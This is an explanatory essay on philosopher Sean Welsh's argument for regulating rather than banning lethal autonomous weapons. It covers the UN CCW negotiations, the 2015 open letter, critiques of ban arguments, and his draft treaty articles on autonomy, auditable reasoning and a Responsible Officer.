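# Sean Welsh's Case for Regulating Rather Than Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons

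## What is the dispute over banning autonomous weapons, and how did Welsh enter it?

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks its own targets once a person has switched it on. Since 2014, governments have argued under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons over whether to ban these weapons, restrict them or leave them to the existing law of war. A coalition of campaign groups and about 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics want a ban. Sean Welsh is a philosopher and computer programmer with a doctorate from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Between 2015 and 2019 he argued that states should regulate autonomous weapons rather than ban them all, and he ended by drafting clauses for a treaty.

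### The weapons, the law and the UN talks

Some of these weapons are old. The Phalanx, a gun that defends a ship at close range, has been in production for decades. Its operator sets the criteria for a target, and the gun then identifies and attacks incoming missiles, aircraft or boats by itself. It could not do its job if a person had to authorise every engagement, as Vincent Müller and Thomas Simpson point out in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Killer Robots* (2014). The crew does have an abort button, but if nobody presses it the Phalanx fires. Specialists call this a human "on the loop". A human "in the loop" has more say: in the example given in The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*, the Patriot anti-missile system picks out a target and then waits for someone to press a button. (Patriot also has an automatic mode, in which it does not wait.)

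Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the Pentagon classifies these weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the target or group of targets, and autonomous if it can select and engage targets without a person. Others define autonomy differently, and until governments agree on a definition, nobody can say whether a ban would require removing the Phalanx from ships.

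International humanitarian law (IHL) governs any weapon used in war, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires forces to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Command responsibility makes commanders answerable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew of, or should have known of, and did not prevent or punish. Supporters of a ban doubt that a machine could apply distinction and proportionality, and they also expect problems in assigning responsibility. A commander who sends out a robot intending a massacre is plainly guilty. But it would be legally difficult, and arguably unfair, to blame an operator for robot actions that nobody could foresee, according to the Harvard Law School International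 Human Rights Clinic's *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty*. Lawyers call this problem the accountability gap.

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention contains general provisions, and five attached protocols set rules on particular weapons, including one on landmines and booby traps and one that bans blinding lasers. States could add a sixth protocol for autonomous weapons, but the parties decide by consensus, so a single determined government can block a text. Welsh (2019), in *Regulating Lethal and Harmful Autonomy*, took that rule as a reason to draft a protocol that bans nothing that now exists.

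The parties to the CCW held three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, on what the UN calls "lethal autonomous weapons systems". In December 2016 they set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), to continue the work. Teicher (2025) records in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* that 86 countries and many non-governmental organisations attended its first session in November 2017. Holland Michel (2026) reports in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* that the CCW is still the main forum for these negotiations.

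### The call for a ban

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition coordinated by Human Rights Watch, was the most visible non-governmental organisation in Geneva. It wanted states to act before the weapons spread. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) calls for a pre-emptive ban on weapons that would select and engage targets without "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Nearly everyone in the debate now invokes that standard, but they disagree about what it requires.

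AI researchers joined the call for a ban on 28 July 2015, with an open letter released at their field's main international conference. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney who helped organise it, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the aim was to "help move the UN talks along". Stop Killer Robots (2015) published the text and reported 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

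The signatories had in mind machines such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit a description. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people make the targeting decisions for those. They argued that autonomous weapons would proliferate. If one major military power pushes ahead, they wrote, the others will almost certainly follow. Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or costly materials, so the signatories expected armies to mass-produce them and the black market to supply them to terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. Most newspapers quoted their prediction that these weapons "will become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

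The signatories also argued that most AI researchers do not want to build AI weapons, just as most chemists do not want to build chemical weapons. They said researchers also do not want others to "tarnish" the field by building them, since a public backlash could deprive society of AI's benefits. At the end of the letter, they called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", but they did not define "offensive".

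### Where Welsh came from

Welsh was a doctoral student when the letter appeared. He had a philosophy degree from the University of New South Wales and had worked as a programmer since 1995, and he told Quillette's *Robot Ethics and Colonial Legacies with Sean Welsh* that he chose robot ethics because it combined the two. His thesis, *Exploratory moral code* (2019), is about how to get robots to make moral decisions. He borrowed its method from software engineering, where programmers often write the tests first and then the code that passes them. Welsh collected moral problems, decided the right answer to each, and then wrote logic that would reach it.

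In the well-known runaway trolley case, throwing a switch kills one person and saves five. This choice can be programmed with little more than a value for a human life. In a companion case, a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five, but most people reject the answer that the same arithmetic gives. Welsh told Bartneck (2020), in *The Good Robot*, that his remedy was to add a true-or-false question about whether the person had accepted the risk. When duties clash, the program ranks the outcomes by the interests at stake, in six tiers from fairness to mere wants.

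By 2020 the code handled about 70 cases. In each one, someone had already given the program all the facts it needed. Welsh acknowledged that this was far from handling the open world, where new things happen and nobody supplies the facts. He guessed that a solution would take 40 or 50 years and a huge research effort. His estimate covers robot morality in general, and a narrow military task might be solved much sooner, but it is relevant to what he asked of AI researchers in 2015.

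His book, *Ethics and Security Automata* (2018), applies the method to robots that use force. The chapters follow the stages of a software project, from requirements through design and testing to production. Welsh asks whether such machines can make correct decisions to use force on people, whether anyone should use them if they can, whether they would raise or lower the total risk to humans, and what regulation would suit them.

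### The reply of August 2015

Six days after the letter came out, Welsh (2015) explained in *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* why he had not signed it. He thought the signatories were in effect telling researchers to stop working on autonomous weapons altogether. He believed researchers should keep working on them, because AI and robotics researchers are the best people to solve the serious problems these weapons raise.

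Welsh began with the letter's use of the word "offensive". The Campaign usually demanded a ban on all autonomous weapons, but the letter exempted defensive ones. He suspected a political calculation, because NATO members, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf Emirates had spent billions on Patriot, Phalanx and similar systems and would never support a ban on them. He gave no evidence for this guess about motive, but the underlying observation is sound. Exempting the Phalanx was inconsistent with opposing every machine that selects and engages targets by itself, so the letter should have explained what makes a weapon offensive.

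Welsh answered the fear that military work would "tarnish" AI by saying that "AI was born tarnished". Alan Turing did his wartime work at Bletchley Park for signals intelligence. The US Army funded Martin Seligman's positive psychology, and Daniel Kahneman's research on fast and slow thinking got some of its funding and inspiration from the Israeli military, yet nobody thinks less of either. Welsh also claimed that TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocol, began as a way to keep command of nuclear missiles. The network's designers have rejected that popular story, although the Pentagon did pay for the work. His other examples still show that a military origin need not disgrace a science. But the signatories feared a future backlash against machines that hunt people, and codebreaking in the 1940s is poor evidence of how the public would react to those machines.

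Welsh then listed six concerns that, he said, the letter had left out:

- robots cannot tell friend, foe and civilian apart;
- they cannot judge proportionality, for instance whether killing an important terrorist justifies a risk to children nearby;
- nobody can hold a robot responsible, since it has no free will to praise or blame;
- robots will make war cheaper to enter and so more frequent;
- they will hasten the decline of martial valour that remotely piloted aircraft began;
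- robots should not make the decision to kill people.

The list is fair to the ban's supporters and covers most of what they were saying in Geneva. It is slightly unfair to the letter, which did mention a lower threshold for going to battle, though only to set the point aside as one of many familiar arguments.

To address these concerns, Welsh recommended that researchers start by reading the Australian Defence Force's manual on the law of armed conflict, which he preferred to the American ones because Australia had accepted the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. They would learn from it that soldiers have many duties besides shooting, such as limiting the damage of war and protecting cultural property, and that soldiers must sometimes fire to meet those duties. He thought researchers should then work out which of a soldier's functions a machine could perform, study the risks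 of automation and the failures of human control, and find ways to represent moral and legal rules in a form a machine can process. They should also ask who bears the risk when a robot replaces a soldier, and compare robots with people, counting the psychological harm that combat does even to those who fight from a desk. Governments could then base policy on "hard data derived from experiments".

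This is close to a description of Welsh's own thesis, which doesn't make it wrong. Calls for technical people to take part have also continued. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) makes a similar case for involving AI researchers at every stage of regulation, and raises the same concern as the letter about protecting the openness of the field. But Welsh's programme has two weaknesses. First, if researchers prove that a machine cannot follow the rules, Welsh tells them to design one that can, so it is hard to see which experimental result would support a ban. Second, the experiments would test how a weapon behaves, while the letter was about how weapons spread. A robot that obeyed the manual perfectly could still start an arms race, and someone who bought it on the black market could load different rules. Welsh's only answer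 on that point in 2015 was that the AI arms race had started in the 1940s and never stopped.

Toby Walsh defended the letter in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*, published on 14 August 2015. Walsh (2015) was answering another critic, the philosopher Jai Galliott, who had called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" (Galliott, 2015), and he never mentions Welsh. Some of his points also apply to Welsh's reply. He said that the people who wrote the letter had nothing against defensive systems, and that a weapon can be banned after it is already in use, as anti-personnel mines were, with 46 million destroyed since. Walsh also asked anyone who opposed a ban to say "what endpoint they are proposing instead". Welsh's reply proposed a programme of research but no endpoint.

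Müller and Simpson had already proposed regulation in a November 2014 memo for the Blavatnik School of Government, under the slogan "regulate, don't ban". They wanted standards agencies and licensing bodies to allow only weapons that put civilians at less risk than human soldiers do, and they wanted manufacturers and users who ignored the standards to be liable for war crimes. Welsh's later treaty drafts instead forbid states to hand certain targeting functions to a machine, and do not require weapons to perform better than humans.

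After 2015 Welsh kept close to the UN calendar, as the session dates in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* show:

- 3 August 2015: the reply to the open letter, between the informal CCW meetings of 2015 and 2016.
- 13 November 2017: *Three ways robots can save lives in war* (2017), on the day the GGE's first session opened.
- 16 November 2017: The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017), Welsh's working definitions, during the same session.
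- 23 August 2018: Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018), Welsh's fullest answer to the arguments for a ban, four days before the GGE session of 27–31 August.
- 27–28 January 2019: the two draft protocols, at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Honolulu, two months before the GGE session of 25–29 March.

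## Why does Welsh think the arguments for a ban fail?

In his 2018 essay for Quillette, Welsh says he has never found the case for a ban as decisive as its supporters do. He sorts their arguments into four groups: autonomous weapons can't obey the law of war, they will have bad political effects, it is intuitively wrong for a machine to kill, and the weapons are risky. He also widens the subject from killing to "combat robots" that deter, capture or wound, because he thinks a democratic army exists for defence and can often defend without killing.

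### Can a machine obey the law of war?

Welsh's evidence on distinction is Microsoft's Seeing AI, a phone app that describes the surroundings to people with poor sight. By 2018 it could recognise people and describe their age and clothes. Welsh reasons that a military version could report a particular model of tank and 27 soldiers wearing the insignia of a named Russian division. For simple cases of proportionality, he proposes a look-up table that matches each target to a weapon: an anti-ship missile for a ship, an anti-tank missile for a tank, a bullet for an infantryman.

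The table stops an army from firing a missile at one man, but proportionality is about harm to civilians, and the table has no column for them. Welsh himself raises the hard case of a tank next to a kindergarten, and comments that nothing of this kind "strikes me as impossible to solve". The tank and the missile are the same as before, but the machine would also need to know whether children are in the building, how far the blast will reach, and how much the tank matters at that moment. It matters a great deal if it is shelling a trapped platoon, and hardly at all if it has been abandoned.

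Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends these weapons at much greater length than Welsh does, and he thinks a machine could manage part of this. Armies already have methods for estimating civilian harm, and programmers could build them in. He accepts that machines will struggle to judge military advantage, and that advantage and harm can't always be compared on one scale, but he argues that soldiers are no better at it. The US government's ASIMOV programme funds research on the problem and aims to measure the "ethical difficulty" of tasks that autonomous systems might be given. The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* attacks the programme for trying to score whether civilian deaths are "worth it". Welsh could instead propose a cruder rule that forbids the machine to fire near any school, and accept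 that it will sometimes spare a tank that a person could lawfully have destroyed.

Recognizing surrender may be easier for an autonomous weapon than it seems. The law protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, so the weapon has to recognize signals such as raised hands or a white flag, which Heller argues a camera can detect. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that these signals vary from place to place and that some people fake them. Heller replies that faked signals also deceive human soldiers.

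The wounded are a harder case, because an unconscious man gives no signal. Welsh's example of a targeting rule is to shoot a human "wearing an enemy uniform and carrying a weapon". A machine following that rule literally would shoot an unconscious man whose rifle is still strapped to him, or a soldier who walks out to surrender with his rifle held over his head. Welsh meant the rule only as an illustration, and any programmer would add exceptions, but each exception requires the machine to recognise what a person is doing as well as what they are wearing.

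Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a reply to Heller, doubt that machine vision can do this. They cite research that found too little data to train networks to detect violent behaviour, and they warn that bad weather or a poor image can cause a system to make mistakes. They also found that one of Heller's accuracy figures, 94.78%, came from a company that classifies photos of consumer goods, and that another, for spotting guns, came from a promotional video for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels. Welsh's phone app has the same weakness as evidence, because the menus it reads aren't disguised to fool it. Machine vision has improved a lot since 2018, but this supports Welsh's case more for recognising tanks and uniforms than for recognising an enemy who is trying to fool the camera.

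Still, none of this shows that every autonomous weapon must break the law. A weapon that hunts submarines in the open ocean, for example, will meet few civilians. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* makes the general point that the class of weapons is so broad that nobody can know in advance, from the concept alone, that all of them will be unlawful. That seems right, and it is enough to defeat the legal argument for a total ban, though it does not support using such weapons in a town.

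### Would a ban prevent an arms race?

The open letter of 2015, as Walsh recalled, called for a ban to prevent a military AI arms race. Welsh replies that mistrust, old grievances and strategic rivalry cause arms races, and that a ban would remove none of these. He adds that AI is now mostly civilian. The world spends about 2% of its output on defence, so he expects about 2% of AI to be defence-related, and he cites a report that only two of the top 100 American AI firms had defence contracts.

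The 2% figure is a guess by analogy. Even if it is right, more people can get hold of parts that come from civilian industry, which makes the other worry in the letter more serious. Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, develops this worry in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them. Since they don't need individual supervision, one person could launch them all at once, perhaps with instructions to kill every male in a city between the ages of 12 and 60. Russell calls them cheap, selective and scalable weapons of mass destruction.

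In 2017, Russell helped turn this scenario into a short film, *Slaughterbots*. Welsh dismisses the film as propaganda, as does Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon adviser who wrote a book on autonomous weapons. The film was certainly meant to frighten people, but it is also based on an argument that removing the operator removes a limit on how many people a small group can kill. Welsh's point about rivalry doesn't address this. A better objection is that building a million armed drones takes a large industry, so a state is much more likely to build them than a terrorist cell, though terrorists might still buy or steal some.

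A ban also doesn't have to end a rivalry to be useful. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap weapons of mass extermination, and Nixon gave them up in 1969, during the Cold War. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* predicts that a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons would work partly through stigma. Welsh could point out that the Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme. But this mixed history doesn't justify his confidence that the causal claim is weak.

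Russell also describes a compromise that he and some opponents of a ban discussed in 2019. It would prohibit only small anti-personnel weapons, by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload. It was modelled on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding ammunition below 400 grams. States could keep their autonomous submarines and tanks. Russell thinks this would be better than nothing but far worse than a full ban, because states would be accepting that machines may choose whom to kill. The compromise looks more attractive for someone with Welsh's views, because it deals with swarms and still allows existing air defences.

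Supporters of a ban also fear that robots will tempt politicians into war. Welsh answers that reckless politicians are nothing new, citing Francisco López, the dictator who led Paraguay into a war in the 1860s that, by the figure Welsh gives, killed 70% of its adult men. But the worry is that robots would weaken voters' opposition to war. Voters turn against a war when their own soldiers die, and experiments that Heller cites found that they also do so when foreign civilians die. A weapon that spared both would remove both reasons for opposition. Heller rejects nearly every other objection to autonomous weapons but calls this one the most persuasive. He still doesn't think it justifies a ban, because bombers and drones have the same effect, and because a ban would also deny the weapons' protection of soldiers and civilians to a country defending itself.

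### Dignity and speed

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in 2013 that machines lack "morality and mortality" and so should not have powers of life and death over people. He later argued that a human should decide afresh each time whether to use force, even if a machine would be more accurate, so better engineering cannot answer his objection.

Welsh answers it with a different example, in which a friendly robot fights off an enemy who is attacking a friendly human. Most people's intuitions shift, and Welsh asks what is wrong with "good robots killing bad people". He cites polling that the political scientist Michael Horowitz published in 2016. Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and more willing to use them if this would protect US forces.

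Context matters, as Welsh concludes, but his new scenario adds a victim to rescue and makes the target plainly guilty. Anyone would want the rescue to succeed, but that doesn't show whether a person should have approved the shot. Polls don't settle that question either, and they don't all favour Welsh. Russell mentions one in which 61% of adults across 28 countries supported a ban.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives a better reply to Heyns by comparing the autonomous weapon with a mortar. A soldier who fires a mortar at enemy positions doesn't know which men it will kill, and those who die were simply in the wrong place. If this doesn't violate their dignity, it is hard to see why a machine's choice of one enemy soldier over another would. Leveringhaus objects to autonomous weapons for a different reason. A person can refuse to fire, out of pity or for no good reason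 at all, and soldiers often have. Once a machine is on its way, nobody at the point of attack can change their mind. Unlike Heyns's objection, this one might be outweighed if autonomous weapons saved enough lives, but their defenders would have to show that they do.

The two sides have converged little since 2018, as the exchange between Heller and his critics shows. Heller holds, much as Welsh does, that a weapon decides nothing and only carries out rules that people gave it. He compares it with the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, which seeks out any submarine in range, and with soldiers who fire at a suspected position to see who fires back. Schwarz and Renic reply that setting parameters in advance is not the same as deciding in the moment to kill someone. They consider the torpedo a poor comparison for AI that picks targets using a much broader set of criteria, and they argue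 that even a soldier firing at an unseen enemy understands what killing is. Heller calls the belief that machine killing is wrong in itself an "article of faith". Schwarz and Renic use the same phrase for the belief that machines will one day behave better than soldiers. They have a point, but tests could in principle settle whether machines behave better, while nothing comparable could settle whether machine killing is wrong in itself.

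Welsh also objects that requiring a person to approve every target is impractical, because that person needs the right information, time to read the screen and time to press a button. He expects war to become too fast for this, and warns that countries that insist on human approval risk losing their next war. The argument is very strong for a ship under missile attack, but much weaker for a strike on a building that will still be there in an hour.

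Schwarz and Renic report that operators who work with the Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses AI to suggest targets, could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Welsh's side can cite this figure to show how little scrutiny human approval already involves, while Schwarz and Renic blame a "fetishization of speed" and want armies to resist it. The speed argument is also hard to reconcile with what Welsh says about arms races. If a country must remove people from its decisions because its enemy will, then the weapons themselves create competitive pressure, as the open letter said.

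### Who decides when a machine fires?

Welsh concedes that it is useless to punish a robot that feels nothing, but he argues that a person is responsible instead.

1. A programmer gives the machine an explicit rule about whom to shoot.
2. The machine's sensors detect someone who fits the rule, and it fires, with no more doubt or guilt than a device that records a television programme.
3. So the human made the real decision, at the time of installing the rule.
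4. If the machine learned its behaviour from data, the people who chose the data and installed the system are still responsible.
5. If those people can't explain what their system does, that is no excuse. It makes them "reckless and negligent".

Welsh says legal responsibility can fall on the person who signs off the weapon's configuration, the commander of the unit, or both. The first of these became the Responsible Officer in his 2019 treaty drafts.

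Russell would reject the third step. The people who write a chess program don't decide its moves. The program soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before and calculates its moves from there. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on what its camera picks up after launch, which the operator could not have known. Welsh and Russell are partly talking about different decisions. A person decides that the weapon will attack enemy tanks, and the machine then determines which tank, where and when. The person's decision may be enough to assign blame, but it doesn't satisfy anyone who wants a human to judge each attack.

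Sparrow's "responsibility gap", the moral counterpart of the lawyers' accountability gap, is aimed at the later steps. He argues that killing in war is permissible only if somebody can answer for it, and that nobody can fairly answer for the unforeseen actions of a sufficiently autonomous machine. Welsh's fifth step is a good reply, because the people who fielded the weapon knew that errors of some kind would happen, even though they could not foresee the particular one. Leveringhaus makes the same reply and says that the gap lets those people off "far too easily". Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, adds that armies can avoid offloading moral responsibility if operators understand how the weapons work and feel personally accountable for using them.

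But this reply creates a serious problem for Welsh, because the vision systems he relies on for distinction are deep-learning systems, and their makers can't fully explain why they classify a particular image as they do. By his own standard, anyone who lets such a system choose human targets may be reckless. Leveringhaus takes this reasoning further and concludes that deploying autonomous weapons is, with few exceptions, morally reckless. Welsh could reply that thorough testing can make a system trustworthy even if nobody can explain it, as with many medicines. That would be reasonable, but he would have to drop the demand for explanation that he used to close the gap.

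The law also supports Welsh less than he suggests. He writes that commanders can be liable for the unlawful acts of their "robotic subordinates". According to Heller, nearly all scholars on both sides reject this reading of command responsibility, because a commander answers for a subordinate's crime and a machine cannot commit one. A commander can be directly responsible for a war crime, but only with intent or knowledge, or in some cases recklessness. Negligence is not enough. An officer who honestly believes that a weapon can tell police from soldiers commits no war crime if it kills a group of policemen. Heller doesn't think this justifies a ban, since a soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank also escapes punishment. Still, it means that Welsh needs new law to get the accountability he describes.

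### Would a machine have spared MH17?

In July 2014 a Buk missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Welsh uses the case to show that people in control can also do terrible things. He claims that a modern autonomous weapon could have recognised the airliner in 50 milliseconds with an IFF ("identification, friend or foe") poll, in which a radio signal prompts an aircraft's transponder to send back its identity.

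The case compares a state-of-the-art machine with a badly informed crew. A fairer comparison would give the crew the same equipment. An army could fit a human-operated missile launcher with a check that blocks the launch when it detects a civilian transponder, without making the weapon autonomous. The case therefore supports better identification, whether a person or a machine fires.

Automated air defences have also contributed to wrongful shootings, and IFF was part of the problem. In March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, the Tornado's IFF had probably failed, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Ten days later another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed the pilot. A machine that queried the Tornado's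 IFF in 50 milliseconds would, like the Patriot, have received no reply.

The case of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, is harder to classify. In July 1988 it shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing 290 people. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) explains that the ship's air-defence system, Aegis, has a mode in which it can carry out a whole engagement by itself. On that day, though, people made the decision. Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, while crew members reported that it was diving towards them. That helps Welsh's case, but the crew had also picked up a military IFF code, probably from another aircraft at the same airport, and attached it to the airliner. In these cases people and machines failed together, each passing mistakes to the other, so the cases don't show which would do better alone.

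### The risks and the case in favour

Welsh thinks that the most substantial arguments about autonomous weapons concern risk, and he concedes several risks. Hackers might turn a weapon against its own side during a battle. A machine might misclassify a target or miss a morally relevant detail. Commanders who no longer fear for their troops might send robots deeper into enemy territory, exposing civilians there to more of the danger. Leveringhaus adds that autonomous weapons could remain a danger after a war, as unexploded bombs do, since somebody has to find an autonomous submarine on the high seas and switch it off.

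Welsh weighs these against military necessity and the reduction of other risks. He had given examples of how robots reduce risk in *Three ways robots can save lives in war* in November 2017. The first is bomb disposal, which, as Welsh says, nobody objects to. Bomb disposal robots are mostly remote-controlled and attack no one, so we can learn little from them about autonomous weapons.

His second example is clearing buildings room by room. In the Second World War, soldiers died when they picked up whisky bottles and cigarette packets that concealed triggers, and Islamic State fighters later disguised booby traps as bricks. A robot could search for wiring and pressure sensors without risking human life. Welsh expects later models to carry weapons and fight ambushers too, which is again difficult because families may be hiding in the same rooms. But a robot has no life to protect, so it can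 wait for a clearer view before it fires.

In the third and most interesting case, Welsh imagines robots guarding safe havens for refugees, to prevent massacres like those at Srebrenica and in Rwanda, with human peacekeepers supervising at little or no risk to themselves. Missile defences could protect the haven from air attack, and companies already sold sentry robots for the ground. The proposal answers a real problem, because outside governments have often been unwilling to risk their soldiers for strangers. It also shows that making force less risky to use is not always bad. The proposal is weakest at the perimeter, where a robot would have to tell attackers from refugees running towards it for help.

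Welsh denies that delegating the decision to kill to a machine crosses a new moral line. He argues that Confederate forces crossed it in 1864, when their landmines killed Union soldiers storming Fort McAllister in Georgia. General Sherman did not treat the fort's commander as a war criminal and even gave him dinner. In Welsh's view, adding more variables and a computer does not change the basic choice to delegate. But if delegating to a mine is the same choice, the history of mines supports a ban at least as well as it supports Welsh's position. Days before the assault, after a mine on the road maimed one of his officers, Sherman called it "not war, but murder" and made prisoners dig up the rest. Welsh also notes that states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

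Welsh's main argument for delegation is that if robots can perform a lawful military task more precisely than humans and with less risk of error, it is arguably right to let them. He admits that this is a "big technical 'if'". Russell points out that the argument also assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use drones now. If more parties use them, more often and in less clear situations, civilian deaths could rise even though each strike is more accurate. Autonomous weapons may not spare soldiers either. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues from history that when evenly matched powers fight for survival, they escalate until the outcome depends on large numbers of people, whatever technology they began with.

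Much then depends on who has the burden of proof. The Blog of the APA puts it on the ban's supporters, whose arguments must outweigh the good that the weapons could do. Leveringhaus puts it on the weapons' defenders. Welsh is closer to Leveringhaus than the tone of his essay suggests, because his argument is conditional: an army that relies on it has to show, for each weapon and each task, that the machine makes fewer mistakes.

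## What would Welsh's protocol allow, forbid and require?

Welsh left that burden of proof out of his treaty drafts, which divide an attack into steps and specify which steps a machine may take and which need a person. He had named the steps in November 2017, while the GGE was meeting in Geneva. Britain and Australia were calling a ban premature because nobody had agreed on definitions, and the Dutch delegation suggested that people propose working definitions. Welsh offered his in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

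### Autonomy in thirds

Welsh used the roboticist George Bekey's definition of autonomy as the ability to operate in the real world for an extended period without any external control. He divided targeting into three "critical functions": defining a class of targets, selecting a particular target and engaging it. Many weapons also navigate or land by themselves, but Welsh observed that no one argues for banning that. He called a weapon "fully autonomous" only if it performs all three functions with no external control.

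Welsh scored weapons by how many of the three functions they perform by themselves. Patriot only selects by itself, so it is one-third autonomous. Phalanx and C-RAM, a defence against artillery fire, both select and engage, so they are two-thirds autonomous. Naval and anti-tank mines get the same score because programmers have defined the signatures that set them off. His only example of full autonomy is Skynet, the fictional computer system in the *Terminator* films, which decides without human direction to attack humanity.

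The score is useful because it shows that people still decide what a mine or a Phalanx attacks, but it is crude. Both weapons score two-thirds, even though a Phalanx crew can abort an engagement and nobody can call off a mine. Patriot's score depends on its setting, and in automatic mode it would also be two-thirds. The score also leaves out the surroundings, so a mine in the open sea and a drone over a city could score the same.

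### The loop and the wider loop

Welsh warned that keeping a human on the loop, like the Phalanx crew with its abort button, allows human control but does not guarantee it, because the crew may be distracted, dead or overloaded with data. Other weapons, such as the Israeli Harpy, leave people out of the loop. The Harpy flies a search pattern over a chosen area and attacks enemy radars that match its criteria. Its operators know what type of target it will attack but not which one, and they cannot stop the attack.

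The Harpy example comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by AIV and CAVV, two bodies that advise the Dutch government on foreign affairs and international law. They pointed out that before a Harpy takes off, people have already set the military objective, chosen the weapon and the type of target, limited the area and the time, and considered the danger to civilians. AIV and CAVV called this process the "wider loop" and argued that any judgement about human control should consider all of it. Their reasoning is close to Welsh's argument that whoever installs a rule makes the real decision. They also cite an article that Welsh published in April 2015 for the idea of a weapon "beyond the wider loop", which would choose targets by rules it made itself. The Dutch concept that Welsh later borrowed was therefore partly based on his own work.

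The wider loop is one answer to what "meaningful human control" requires. In *Meaningful Human Control*, Roff and Moyes (2021) treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needs a collective definition. Among the questions they leave open is whether people should control the weapon itself or the wider situation in which an army uses it. Human Rights Watch (2018) asked for control over selecting and engaging targets, while the Dutch bodies would accept control at an earlier point. A January 2016 article in The Conversation had already distinguished the "policy loop", in which someone makes the targeting rules, from the "firing loop", in which someone or something carries them out. The writer wanted people in both loops where there is time, and a pre-emptive ban on removing them from the policy loop.

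In 2017 Welsh found requiring a human in the loop attractive because it draws a very clear line. But it would ban Phalanx, C-RAM and long-established mines unless states exempted them as "defensive". The alternative was to require at least one person in the wider loop. Welsh expected technologically advanced states to prefer this because weapons that don't have to wait for a human brain would give them an advantage.

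Even so, he thought it prudent to involve two or three people where time permits: one to define the targeting criteria, one to confirm the decision to engage, and perhaps one to confirm the choice of target. He reasoned that people and robots working together are less likely to make egregious mistakes than either alone. He gave no evidence for this, and the Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were also working with machines. His drafts dropped the advice to involve several people and require only one officer.

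### What the two drafts contain

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) urged states to submit treaty text on meaningful human control and said they could conclude a new CCW protocol by the end of 2019. Welsh supplied two drafts in January 2019. Draft A is his interpretation of what the Campaign and its allies want, and Draft B follows the Dutch concept. Both contain bans, and he calls both "tentative and incomplete".

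The first three articles are the same in each. Article 1 limits the protocol to weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and to the critical functions plus activation and deactivation. Article 2 repeats the 2017 definitions and adds that an "autonomous weapons system" is any weapon with autonomy in at least one critical function. This very broad definition includes non-lethal weapons and, Welsh accepts, the mines of the American Civil War. He cares about whether an army hands a machine a real-time decision to harm someone. He refuses to separate "autonomous" weapons from merely "automated" ones, and he avoids defining autonomy by technology, which he thinks changes every few months.

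Article 3 requires "auditable reasoning", a phrase Welsh took from New Zealand's delegation to the CCW. Armies must keep logs of the timestamped data that a weapon uses for its targeting decisions, and reviewers must be able to use those logs to check why the weapon attacked. AIV and CAVV had suggested data recorders for a similar reason. They cited Philip Alston, a former UN special rapporteur, who had noted that existing unmanned weapons stored nothing that would help investigate an unlawful attack.

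Both drafts also require a Responsible Officer, a role Welsh adapted from a "responsibility advisor" proposed by Ron Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. The officer accepts responsibility for the weapon's configuration, fitness for purpose and state of repair, and answers for its actions until someone deactivates it. To accept this responsibility, the officer must understand what the weapon will attack and be satisfied that it can obey IHL. A human may activate the weapon only after these conditions are met.

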